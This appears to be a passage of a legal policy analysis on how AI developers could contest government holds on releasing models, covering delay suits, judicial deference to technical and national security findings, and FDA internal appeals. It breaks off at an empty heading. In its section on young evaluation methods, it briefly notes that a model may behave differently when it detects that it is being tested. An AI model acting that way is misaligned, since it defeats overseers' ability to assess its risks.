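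The case also shows how a deadline can lose its force without a formal extension. Under the FDA's rules, a company that filed a major amendment to its application thereby consented to a new review period of up to 180 days. Barr also complained that the agency sometimes waited until the deadline was near and then "denied" applications provisionally on technicalities. AI companies often change a model shortly before release, so a statute that did not say which changes restart the review period would invite the same disputes.

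### Two cases in which the court set a date

Core Communications, a small telephone company, objected to FCC rules that limited what it could charge other carriers for connecting calls to dial-up internet providers. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the FCC's legal justification in 2000 and again in 2002. The second time, the court left the rules in force because it thought the FCC might find a better justification, but the agency produced none for six years.

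Core first asked for an order in 2004. The FCC replied that its staff had just finished a draft, and the court dismissed the request, relying on that and later assurances. When Core returned in 2007, the agency again said it was about to act. Judge Garland (2008) held in *In re Core Communications, Inc* that promises were no longer enough. The court gave the FCC until November 5, 2008 to explain its authority for the rules, which would otherwise be vacated the next day.

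Core won largely because the FCC had failed to respond to the court's own ruling. Garland distinguished this from the usual case, in which an agency is slow to answer a private request, and noted that the court had been much less patient in similar situations. In *Radio-Television News Directors Association v. FCC* (2000), it acted after only nine months. The FCC had suspended the disputed broadcasting rules for 60 days to satisfy the court, but the judges said this merely postponed a decision and ordered the agency to repeal them. In the Core case, Judge Griffith added that sending a decision back without vacating it can invite agencies to ignore the court, and he pointed to an earlier case in which the court had allowed 90 days, after which the rule would lapse. A developer that wins a first lawsuit but remains under the hold should therefore ask the judge for a deadline straight away.

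Private requests can succeed too, but usually after a long wait. In 1997, environmental groups asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consult another agency about dams that threatened fish in the Snake River. They still had no answer more than six years later, and the D.C. Circuit then gave the commission 45 days to respond, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw.

The closest precedent on national security is the D.C. Circuit's *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012). The State Department had listed the group as a foreign terrorist organization, so its assets could be frozen and its supporters imprisoned. In 2008 the group asked the Secretary of State to remove it from the list, saying it had renounced violence. The Secretary refused in January 2009. In July 2010 the court found that the department had not let the group respond to unclassified evidence, and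 sent the matter back for a new decision. By law the Secretary has 180 days to decide such a request, but about 600 days after the court's ruling, the Secretary had still not decided.

The government argued that judges should not hurry a Secretary who was dealing with constant emergencies and had duties "of the most paramount importance." The court answered that Congress had known about those demands when it set the limit. It was also troubled that, without a ruling from the Secretary, the group stayed on the list and had no decision it could challenge. The court gave the Secretary four months to grant or deny the request and said it would set aside the listing if she did neither.

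An AI agency could expect a court to reject a general plea that its officials were busy with national security, but still to show some patience. The D.C. Circuit cited national security and foreign policy when it refused to remove the group from the list immediately, and it set a deadline of four months instead of the 30 days the group wanted. It also called the Secretary's failure to obey its earlier ruling "decisive," and a developer bringing its first lawsuit would have no earlier ruling to point to. The order did produce a result. Secretary Hillary Clinton revoked the listing on September 28, 2012, according to the American Society of International Law. That was 119 days after the ruling and seven months after the group had asked for the order.

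### Where a fixed deadline decides the case

The Tenth Circuit reads the APA more strictly. If an agency misses a specific date set by Congress, that court treats the decision as "unlawfully withheld." It asks whether a delay was reasonable only when the agency has no concrete deadline.

In the silvery minnow case, the Tenth Circuit held that a lack of resources does not excuse a missed statutory deadline, even though the Secretary had a respectable reason for the delay. Congress had cut off the money for listing species and designating habitats from April 1995 to April 1996, and the Fish and Wildlife Service ended that year with 243 proposed listings to decide. It adopted a published order of priorities that put habitat designations last. The trial judge accepted this and suspended the suit until October 1999. The Tenth Circuit reversed, reasoning that "shall" in a statute is mandatory.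 It also rejected the argument that judges may use their discretion to let an agency go on breaking the law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*.

On these points the ruling is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's Barr decision, in which the agency had missed a deadline and was short of staff, and the court issued no order. The Tenth Circuit's approach gives more effect to the deadline Congress set, while the D.C. Circuit's is more realistic about what happens to everyone else in the queue. Few AI companies could choose the friendlier Tenth Circuit, which covers only Colorado, Utah and four neighboring states. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied the TRAC factors to delayed mining claims.

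Even the strict approach does not guarantee speed. The Tenth Circuit amended its opinion to require designation of the minnow's habitat "as soon as possible" and told the trial judge to consider how much work remained. The dispute was still in court three years later. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Middle Rio Grande Conservancy Dist. v. Norton* (2002) reports that the same court upheld an order to prepare an environmental impact statement and designate the habitat within 120 days. The original deadline had passed more than seven years earlier.

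### Recent attacks on the test

Baoming Chen's case shows how the factors apply when no statute sets a deadline. Chen applied to the immigration service in April 2021 for a waiver he needed to get a visa, and he sued in February 2023. A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit in June 2024. The judge accepted that the agency generally took applications in the order it received them, found this a sufficient "rule of reason," and declined to move Chen ahead of others.

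Chen filed his appeal on a Friday in August 2024, and the agency approved his application the following Monday. In May 2025 the Second Circuit held that the case was moot, although Chen wanted a ruling that the delay had been unlawful. The court found no reasonable likelihood that he would face the same delay again. A developer with a new model every few months would have a better argument that the delay could recur.

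Chen's lawyers, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, they argue that the APA requires only an "unreasonable" delay and that courts have wrongly demanded an "egregious" one. They also object that judges measure an agency against its own usual pace, which lets an agency excuse one delay by pointing to its others. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) gave up the government's right to respond unless the Court asked for a response.

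This is a party's brief, and it overstates its case by describing the law on delay as largely a "dead letter" when the D.C. Circuit has ordered several agencies to act. But the point about wording has support elsewhere. Gavoor and Platt (2025) traced the history of mandamus and concluded that courts have wrongly merged it with claims under the APA. They call the TRAC factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and want judges to examine more closely how an agency works and what deadlines Congress has set. In a 2018 case that Tutt and colleagues cite, the Fourth Circuit also refused to read the mandamus standard into the APA. If more courts followed that decision, developers would no longer have to show that a delay was extreme.

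### A 30-day review on its ninetieth day

Suppose a statute bars a company from releasing a model while an agency decides whether to approve it. The company has supplied everything the agency asked for. The review should have ended on day 30, but by day 90 the agency has neither decided nor explained the delay. Under one version of the statute, the agency "shall" decide within 30 days. The other version requires a decision but sets no date, and the 30 days come from the agency's nonbinding guidance.

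**Rule of reason.** If a statute sets a deadline, the company would argue that Congress has already defined a reasonable time and that the agency has taken three times as long. That is proportionally close to the delay in the Mojahedin case. The agency's best reply is that testing found something unexpected and that it has a written plan for finishing. If there is no statutory deadline, the agency has the stronger position, because 90 days is short compared with the years of delay that courts have usually required. The company would need to show that the agency finishes comparable reviews in about 30 days and has no plan for finishing this one.

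**Congress's timetable.** A missed statutory deadline is the company's best argument, and in the Tenth Circuit it would normally be enough to win a court order. In the D.C. Circuit, the agency would cite Barr's case to show that a missed deadline does not entitle anyone to an order. If the statute sets no deadline, the company can still point to signs that Congress wanted speed, such as a stated purpose of avoiding harm to competition. The agency would reply that Congress could have set a deadline but chose to leave the pace to experts.

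**Health and welfare.** The company might show that hospitals or security teams are waiting for the model. Williams accepted that a business seeking profit can also serve public health. But this factor could easily favor the agency, which would argue that the review itself protects the public. A deadline helps the company by suggesting that Congress weighed the danger to the public and still wanted an answer in 30 days. Without a deadline, a judge would have little basis for rejecting the agency's view that more testing is safer.

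**Competing priorities.** The agency would defend the delay by listing other models waiting for the same testers. A statutory deadline might not help the company much, because its rivals would have the same right to a prompt decision. The company's best answer would be evidence that testing is finished and the file is awaiting an official's decision, or that the agency let later applicants go first. With no deadline, the agency has even more freedom to schedule its work, and a judge would probably accept any consistent order.

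To show harm from the delay, the company would say that the model is losing value every week and that it can never recover its losses from the government. It could add that the D.C. Circuit has recognized that delay can deprive regulated companies of economic opportunities. The agency would call this ordinary commercial loss and point out that the company still sells its older models. If Congress set a deadline, the company can reply that Congress limited how much of that loss it had to bear. Without a deadline, the company would need detailed evidence of harm, such as lost contracts.

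**Impropriety.** The company does not have to prove bad faith, but doing so would greatly improve its chances, especially if officials had held up the model because of an unrelated dispute with the company. The agency should answer with dated records of its work. Unexplained silence looks worse when there is a deadline, because Williams counted "utter indifference to a congressional deadline" as bad faith. In the version without a deadline, two months of silence would look more like an ordinary backlog.

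If the statute had no deadline, the company would probably lose on day 90. With a deadline, it should win in the Tenth Circuit, but the result in the D.C. Circuit would depend mostly on the queue. An unsure judge there might ask the agency for a date, as the court did in 1984. That could still help the company, because the agency may find it easier to decide than to explain to a judge why it cannot, as Chen's sudden approval suggests.

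### An order to decide can produce a refusal

Winning a delay suit does not give a company permission to release its model. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this limit with a telecommunications law that gave the FCC six months to write certain regulations. A court could have ordered the agency to issue them promptly, but could not have dictated their content. In the Mojahedin case, the D.C. Circuit likewise observed that the Secretary could keep the group on the list by "simply denying" its request, and that her decision would then receive "great deference."

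Core and the Mojahedin were each subject to a rule or listing that the court could threaten to remove if the agency missed its new deadline. A developer whose model was lawful to sell until an agency issued a hold could ask for the same terms. But if the law itself forbids release without approval, that threat would not work well, because releasing the model would still be unlawful after a court struck down the overdue review. Congress could solve this by treating an agency's silence as approval, as it has for some requests by telephone companies to the FCC.

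An agency facing a court date might therefore refuse a model it would have approved with a few more weeks of testing. A developer that expects approval may do better to agree to a short extension with a fixed end. If the developer believes the agency will never approve the model, a refusal is still useful. It ends the delay suit but gives the developer a final decision and reasons to challenge.

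## Precedents on deference to technical and national security findings

Once a developer has a written refusal or extension, it can challenge the government's reasons. How closely a judge examines them depends on the kind of question. Suppose a statute lets an agency hold any AI model with a "dangerous cyber capability," and the agency holds one that broke into several simulated computer networks during testing. Judges decide for themselves what that phrase means, because it is a question of law. They usually accept the agency's answer to the technical question of whether the test shows that the model could attack real networks, if the answer is reasonable and well explained. They are even more reluctant to overrule a national security judgment, such as whether the release would endanger the country, although they have done so when the evidence was weak.

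Much of the argument in such a case would be about whether the dispute raises a question of law or of expert judgment. The developer would say that the agency had misread the statute, and the government would say that the developer merely disagreed with the agency's experts.

### What the statute means

For 40 years, the doctrine named after *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) generally required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises et al. v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishing companies objected to a federal rule that could make them pay for observers to monitor their catch. The Court held that the APA requires judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means, even if the subject is technical. Chief Justice Roberts added that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity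 concerns the extent of an agency's own power.

A judge's power to interpret a statute without deferring to the agency would help a developer most if the agency relied on an older statute that does not mention AI, because the judge would decide whether that statute covered the model. The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance.

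Agencies still have considerable influence under the ruling. Judges may consider an agency's interpretation, and they give it more weight if it is thorough, consistent and dates from about the time Congress passed the law. Under the APA, judges also review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can give the agency further discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate." The Court's examples include a nuclear safety law about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard," a term the law requires the regulator to define. In such cases, judges decide how far the discretion extends and check that the agency has reasoned properly within it.

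A court's deference to the agency would therefore depend heavily on how an AI statute was worded. If Congress left "dangerous cyber capability" undefined, a court would look for the best reading of the term. If Congress added "as defined by the agency," a developer would usually have to show that the agency's definition was unreasonable or went beyond what Congress had allowed.

### When courts accept the agency's science

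Litigants have difficulty turning a technical dispute into a legal one to avoid deference. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), environmental groups wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to update its environmental study for a dam it was building in Oregon's Rogue River basin, after two state biologists wrote a memorandum warning of harm to salmon. The Corps had to update the study only if the new information was "significant." The groups argued that whether it was significant was a legal question on which the Corps deserved no deference. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties were arguing about whether the biologists were right, which was a technical question.

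The biologists had estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young chinook salmon by 60 to 80%. The Corps answered that nobody had validated the model behind the estimate, and the state's own scientists later lowered the figure to between 30 and 40%. By the Corps' calculations, the dam would warm the river in only three months of the year studied, and by no more than 0.6 degrees. The Corps also hired two outside experts, who found faults in the research the memorandum relied on.

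The Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. But it also said the Corps had to take a "hard look" at the memorandum, and the Corps won because it had answered the biologists in detail. An AI agency would do well to answer a developer's technical objections in the same way, and the developer would do well to submit them while the agency is still deciding. The Corps did not receive the memorandum until after the groups had sued, and the Court thought this made the biologists' concerns look less serious.

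Government lawyers would probably also quote the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its power plant licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody had yet operated a permanent repository. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) recounts that the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule and that Judge Bazelon faulted the Commission for keeping the boards from considering the uncertainty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science," where a court must generally be "at its most deferential."

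The Commission had disclosed the scientific uncertainty and made conservative estimates of the risks, according to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*. Both helped it win. An AI agency could make good use of this case if it admitted the weaknesses of its test and explained why it still preferred to err on the side of safety, but it would have more trouble if it presented a weak result as certain.

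The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) repeated the "most deferential" language and applied deference more widely. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the Board's environmental study, at more than 3,600 pages, had not fully analyzed the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed because the Board had no power over drilling or refining, and the environmental law only required it to prepare a report. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a study if those choices fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness."

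Even here, the Court distinguished questions of law from questions of fact. Zeeh's *NEPA Declawed* (2026) explains that judges still interpret the statute independently. They decide what "detailed" means, for example, while the agency decides which details a particular study needs. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the majority still went beyond precedent, because it took the deference that earlier cases had reserved for matters such as scientific predictions and extended it to almost every part of an environmental review.

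A developer could distinguish the railway case in two ways. First, an AI statute would presumably limit when the agency may impose a hold, whereas the environmental law does not limit what an agency finally decides. Second, the challengers in Utah were outsiders trying to stop a project that the government had approved, while a developer under a hold is much more like an applicant whose project the government refuses. Kavanaugh said in a footnote that such an applicant may still argue that the agency weighed environmental harm too heavily or had no power to consider it.

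### When the explanation fails

Eighteen days after the nuclear waste ruling, the Supreme Court ruled against a different safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Companies could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The department expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts were easy to detach. After a new U.S. president took office, the agency decided that the safety benefits had become too doubtful and rescinded the requirement.

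In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acted arbitrarily and capriciously when it rescinded a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency doubted that automatic belts would significantly increase seatbelt use, but even if it was right, it had not considered requiring airbags. A narrower majority also found its reasoning about the belts too weak. The agency had not taken into account that people have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it.

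Pierce (2026) calls the opinion a "demanding version" of an agency's duty to give reasons. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." The judges only had to notice that the agency had left out an obvious alternative, without working out for themselves how many lives airbags would save.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) rested on a similar gap. The EPA's plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines set emission controls for 23 states, choosing the measures that would be most cost-effective if all 23 took part. But the plan would apply unchanged to the remaining states if any dropped out, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Court orders in other cases soon removed 12 states. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and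 companies that had sued. Justice Gorsuch acknowledged that there might be a reason the number of states did not matter, but he found none in the EPA's published rule, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Ohio v. EPA* (2024).

Justice Barrett, dissenting for four justices, thought the majority had misunderstood the EPA's method. In her view, the agency had based its limits on what controls would cost at each type of plant, so the number of states made little difference. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* criticized the Court for deciding an important public health question without full briefing. The disagreement shows that judges in a hurry can mistake a point they do not understand for one the agency failed to explain. An AI agency could reduce that risk by writing its findings for readers who know nothing about model testing.

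These cases can be reconciled by looking at whether the agency had answered the main objections. The Corps and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done so, and the Court refused to replace their answers with its own. In the airbag and ozone cases, the majority saw an important objection that the agency had not answered. A developer would therefore do well to look first for what is missing from the administrative record, since asking a judge to prefer the developer's experts would seldom work.

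### When the agency changes its tests

AI developers may well complain that the government judged them by a different test from the one it had told them to expect. E-cigarette companies made this complaint in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). They needed the FDA's approval to sell flavored liquids, and its guidance had suggested that long-term clinical studies would probably be unnecessary. In 2021 the agency refused their applications, saying they lacked strong evidence, such as a randomized trial or a study following users over time, that flavored liquids helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did.

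Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* reports that the Fifth Circuit called this a "regulatory switcheroo." The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers whether people have seriously relied on the old position, but the Court found that the FDA had not really changed its position. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the Fifth Circuit had too readily treated ambiguous guidance full of caveats as a firm commitment. Congressional Digest's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* reports the Court's conclusion that the refusals were "sufficiently consistent" with the guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between products and types of device.

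The companies' remaining argument concerned their plans for keeping the products away from young people. The FDA had told applicants that such plans were important, but then did not consider the ones these companies submitted. The agency argued that this error was harmless because the plans would not have changed the result. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong standard to reject that defense and told it to reconsider, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

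An AI agency would probably write equally cautious guidance, because its tests have to change as models improve. A statement that it "may consider" certain evaluations would not prevent it from using others. A developer would have a much stronger case if the agency had specified the test and passing score in writing, then applied a different standard without saying so. A developer should ask for that commitment before a review begins, though the agency may refuse.

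### What national security requires

When a lawsuit involves national security, the government may refuse to show its evidence, and it may ask the court to trust its assessment of the danger.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with secrecy in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a federal body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop construction. In September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor the president explained the danger in their orders or gave Ralls any evidence to rebut.

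The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but the D.C. Circuit held that it did not bar a constitutional challenge to the procedure. Because the order deprived Ralls of property, the company was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut it. It had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not consider whether the wind farms posed a security risk. The ruling came 22 months after Ralls sued, and the company eventually sold the projects under a settlement.

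Because this precedent rests on the Constitution, it could be especially useful under export controls, where Congress has removed ordinary APA review. A developer would first have to show that the hold deprived it of property, which should be easier for a model already on sale than for one that can't legally be released without approval. The government could also argue that an emergency justified acting first and disclosing evidence later. If officials had classified the tests, perhaps because they used real software vulnerabilities, the unclassified file might contain little for the developer to rebut.

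#### Thin evidence

The judge in two 2021 cases looked at the evidence itself. In January that year, the Defense Department designated the smartphone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company." An executive order barred Americans from investing in companies with that label. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry for service to the state.

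Xiaomi sued on January 29, and Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction on March 12. He noted that hundreds of other business leaders had won the same award and that 5G and AI have many civilian uses. The government had warned him not to second-guess a national security decision, but he doubted that serious security interests were at stake, partly because the department had not used its power for almost two decades after Congress granted it. The government later agreed to remove the designation.

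In May 2021 the same judge ruled for Luokung, a mapping and navigation company. The statute covered companies owned by, controlled by, or affiliated with the Chinese military. He rejected the department's broad reading of "affiliated" and found that its evidence did not show a close enough connection. In both cases he interpreted the statute, then asked whether the facts in the record fit it. A developer could follow the same approach if an AI statute defined danger specifically.

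One trial judge issued these rulings, and a fuller record can change the result. In July 2025 another judge in the same court upheld the department's listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, under a newer statute. The department had removed Hesai from the list and then put it back with a more detailed explanation. An AI agency that lost because of a thin record could likewise reissue its hold with a more detailed explanation.

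#### TikTok's fast but unsuccessful challenge

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is less encouraging for developers. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. Any challenge had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. TikTok petitioned on May 7, and the court heard argument on September 16 and upheld the law on December 6. TikTok applied to the Supreme Court on December 16. The Court agreed two days later to hear the case, held argument on January 10 and ruled unanimously for the government on January 17.

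In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied. It accepted that the government had an important interest in preventing China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, and gave weight to the government's prediction that China might do so. It did not require proof that China had already misused TikTok's data. The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok could not see, but the Court did not rely on it.

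The whole challenge took 255 days, even with a fixed deadline, a direct route to an appeals court and an unusually fast Supreme Court stage of 32 days. Eight consecutive 30-day holds would have ended sooner. Still, the Supreme Court's speed shows that judges can act quickly when they have a reason to.

The case is also an imperfect guide to an AI hold because Congress had singled out TikTok after years of concern about foreign control. An agency that held an American company's model after a few weeks of testing could not claim the same backing. But a broad statute can leave a court with few limits to enforce. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion from Pentagon contracts because balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department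 of War*.

A developer might bring a free-speech claim to reduce the deference courts give to agency findings. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, argues that courts should defer less than usual to agency science when a decision burdens constitutional rights. The TikTok ruling suggests that such a claim would bring closer review, but that judges would still give weight to predictions about security.

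### A finding of dangerous cyber capability

The agency in the earlier example might have run ten tests, seen the model break into simulated networks in six of them, and extended the hold with a short statement that the model had a "dangerous cyber capability." A judge who knew nothing about hacking could still look for several defects in that decision.

If the agency never published a threshold, that alone would probably not defeat the hold, because agencies can usually develop standards case by case. But the agency has to explain in its decision why six successes were too many. If it had allowed another company to release its model after seven successes on the same tests, and gave no reason for the difference, the developer would have a strong argument that the decision was arbitrary.

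The developer may also have sent evidence that the agency ignored, such as logs showing that the version it planned to sell refused most of the same tasks. Ignoring that evidence would be a serious defect, since the Corps won its case by examining the evidence against its position. The agency might reply that the logs would not have changed its mind. The developer should therefore explain in its original submission exactly which part of the agency's finding the logs contradict.

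An agency's failure to compare the held model with models already on sale is harder to judge. If customers can already buy a system that passes the same tests, the hold may do little for public safety. The developer would compare this omission to the auto safety agency's failure to consider airbags. If the statute required the agency to consider the added risk from a release, the comparison with existing models would be essential. If the statute covered any model above a fixed level of danger, the agency could reasonably respond that the sale of one dangerous model does not justify the release of another.

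The most promising defect to challenge is a conclusion that the test does not support. For example, the testers might have removed the model's safeguards, given it the network's source code and switched off the defenses. Success under those conditions could show that the model might help a skilled attacker who obtained its weights, but not, without further explanation, that an ordinary customer could use the hosted version to break into a bank. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar mismatch in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994). The EPA had used a general model of how gases spread to classify an industrial chemical as high-risk. The manufacturers pointed out that the chemical is solid at ordinary temperatures, and the court found that the EPA had not justified using the model for it.

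Small samples raise a similar problem. If a model succeeds in six of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. A judge could see that this result is too weak to support a finding that the model "reliably" breaks into networks. But if the agency wrote that the rate was uncertain and that even 26% would be unacceptable, it would have given the kind of cautious explanation that the Supreme Court accepted in the nuclear waste case.

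A court would leave most other technical judgments to the agency, including which simulated networks to use, how much help to give the model and how far laboratory results predict attacks on real systems. If the agency's testers and the developer's testers both had reasonable views, the court would let the agency choose between them. It would therefore be likely to defer to the agency if a developer based its case on a rival benchmark.

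Most of these defects are failures of explanation, so a developer that proved one might remain under the hold while the agency wrote a better decision. The developer would be in a stronger position if the agency's own test results contradicted its conclusion.

### Whether young evaluation methods deserve the same deference

The precedents on technical facts mostly involve fields older than AI testing, such as fisheries biology and nuclear engineering. Whether courts should treat AI evaluations the same way is debatable.

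The case for deference starts with the nuclear waste ruling, in which Justice O'Connor called for the most deference at the frontiers of science, where nobody could yet check the Commission's prediction against experience. Judges are no better than an agency at resolving that kind of uncertainty, and Congress would have given the decision to the agency. If courts insisted on settled methods, the government might be unable to act on a new danger until someone had been harmed. That delay would be especially serious for an open model, because nobody can recall it after release.

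Opponents can reply that an agency must have expertise before courts defer to it. By the time of the nuclear ruling, the Commission and its predecessor had regulated civilian reactors for more than two decades. No agency has comparable experience with frontier AI models. Evaluation results can change with the wording of the instructions, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A poor evaluation might therefore miss a real danger as easily as exaggerate one.

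An agency has a good reason to keep its test questions private, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. But this secrecy makes errors harder to find, since outside scientists cannot repeat a test they have not seen. Strong deference could also encourage officials to present a policy choice as a technical result. A test can estimate how often a model succeeds in an attack, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a policy choice.

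Both sides can find support in the dam case. The Supreme Court allowed the Corps to discount a prediction from an unvalidated model, and a developer could argue that the government's benchmark should be discounted for the same reason. But the Court was letting an agency choose between experts, and it did not hold that agencies must validate their own methods before using them.

The D.C. Circuit's cases on environmental models suggest a reasonable compromise. The court accepts that every model simplifies, but expects an agency to respond when the facts contradict its predictions. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the court broadly accepted the EPA's method of forecasting power plant activity. It still sent the growth estimates back for a better explanation because activity in some states had already passed the level that the EPA predicted for 2007. An AI developer could make a similar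 argument if a similar AI model had been on sale for months without the attacks that the agency's test predicted. The agency would then have to explain why.

The length of the hold should matter too. A judge might reasonably accept a rough test as grounds for a first 30-day hold, when the alternative is to release a model that officials have barely examined. A third extension based on the same ten tests would be harder to justify, because the agency would have had time to run more tests and let outside experts check its methods.

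## Internal appeals in existing agencies and how they perform

A judge reviews whether an agency adequately explained its finding. The person deciding an internal appeal can also consider whether the finding is correct, and may know enough to check the analysis. That could suit a developer who thinks the government misread a test. Federal agencies already hear such appeals for drug trials, aviation certificates, pipelines and exports, but their rules differ in ways that would matter a great deal to a company under a 30-day hold.

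### Drug trials

A company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial with a clinical hold. Like an AI release hold, a clinical hold keeps a product from people while officials examine the risk. The company can appeal the reasons for the hold under 21 CFR 10.75 and 312.48, according to the FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*.

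A company appealing an FDA decision must first ask the original reviewers to reconsider. It can then appeal to the next manager above the official who made the decision. If that manager denies the appeal, the company can file a new one at the next level, up to the head of the FDA center concerned. After that, it can ask for review by the Commissioner, who may decline. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), an FDA guidance document that does not bind the agency, describes these steps. The FDA issued the current edition in May 2019.

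Under the guidance, the manager should respond within 30 days. The response can be a decision, a request for a meeting or more information, or a notice that the manager is consulting experts. A new 30-day period begins once the meeting or consultation is over or the information arrives. If the manager misses this target, the center should explain the delay and estimate when it will finish. The FDA then records a missed goal, but the company does not win by default and the hold stays in place.

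The guidance assigns no burden of proof, but in practice the company has to persuade a manager that the staff were wrong, using only the information the staff already had. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new information. Under section 10.75, reproduced in FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions*, the matter goes back to the lower level if the company presents new information. The FDA reasons that the first official might have decided differently after seeing it.

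Under the guidance, an appeal does not automatically suspend a clinical hold. A company can petition separately for a stay, but the FDA does not intend to accept an appeal on the same matter while it considers the petition. It treats lawsuits the same way. *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden 2020) describes how the agency refused an appeal from the drug maker Amgen because the company was suing over the same issue. An AI agency with this policy would force a developer to choose between appealing internally and asking a judge for interim relief.

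A company also cannot appeal FDA advice, which the agency considers optional. An AI appeal system with the same limit would not have covered the government's request that OpenAI restrict the launch of GPT-5.6.

#### How FDA appeals turn out

The fullest record comes from the FDA's own study of appeals to its drug center from 2003 to 2014, which Golden summarizes. The center accepted 81% of appeals for review and granted 16% of those, so about 13% of all appeals succeeded. It most often refused to consider an appeal because the company had included new information, and next most often because the company had not asked the original reviewers to reconsider.

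The median response time was 30 days for appeals that stopped at one level of management, 211 days for those that went through two levels, and 256 days for those that went through three. Of 29 appeals that took a manager's decision to a higher level, only one led to a complete reversal. At that pace, an AI developer's appeal through two levels would take longer than seven consecutive 30-day holds.

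These figures may make the system look harsher than it is. Drawing on their experience as lawyers for drug companies, Torrente and Kaur (2018) argue in *Formal Dispute Resolution* that a company can get much of what it wants even when its appeal is formally denied. In one of their cases, reviewers had demanded at least one more clinical study of a drug for a life-threatening condition. The FDA denied the appeal but sent the existing data to an advisory committee, which voted in favor. The agency then approved the drug without the extra study.

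From 2015 through 2018, the lawyers helped with at least nine products that completed the appeals process. They believe the FDA would count these as 12 appeals, of which it granted three. By their count, seven of the nine companies won an easier path to approval. The lawyers have an interest in encouraging appeals, and they advise clients against filing weak ones, so their success rate is probably well above average. But their cases show that the share of appeals granted is a poor measure of what companies get.

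The FDA sent 15 of 16 responses to appeals on time in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. In 2025 it sent six on time, and a seventh was not yet due. These figures do not show when companies got a decision, because an interim reply counts as a response. In the earlier study, 29% of accepted appeals drew an interim reply.

The number of responses fell from 35 in 2020 to seven in 2025. Companies are far more likely to answer the FDA's concerns about a trial than to appeal. In 2024 the agency received 288 responses to clinical holds and replied to 91% of them within 30 days. An AI developer might similarly get its model released sooner by adding a safeguard than by proving that the finding was wrong. This helps little if the developer thinks the safeguard is unnecessary or would spoil the product.

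Large companies brought 23% of the disputes in the 2003 to 2014 study, while small and medium-sized companies brought 67%. Golden suggests that large companies settle more disagreements informally. They also have more products to fall back on and must keep dealing with the same officials. The biggest AI companies may do the same, which would leave formal appeals mostly to start-ups.

### Emergency aviation orders

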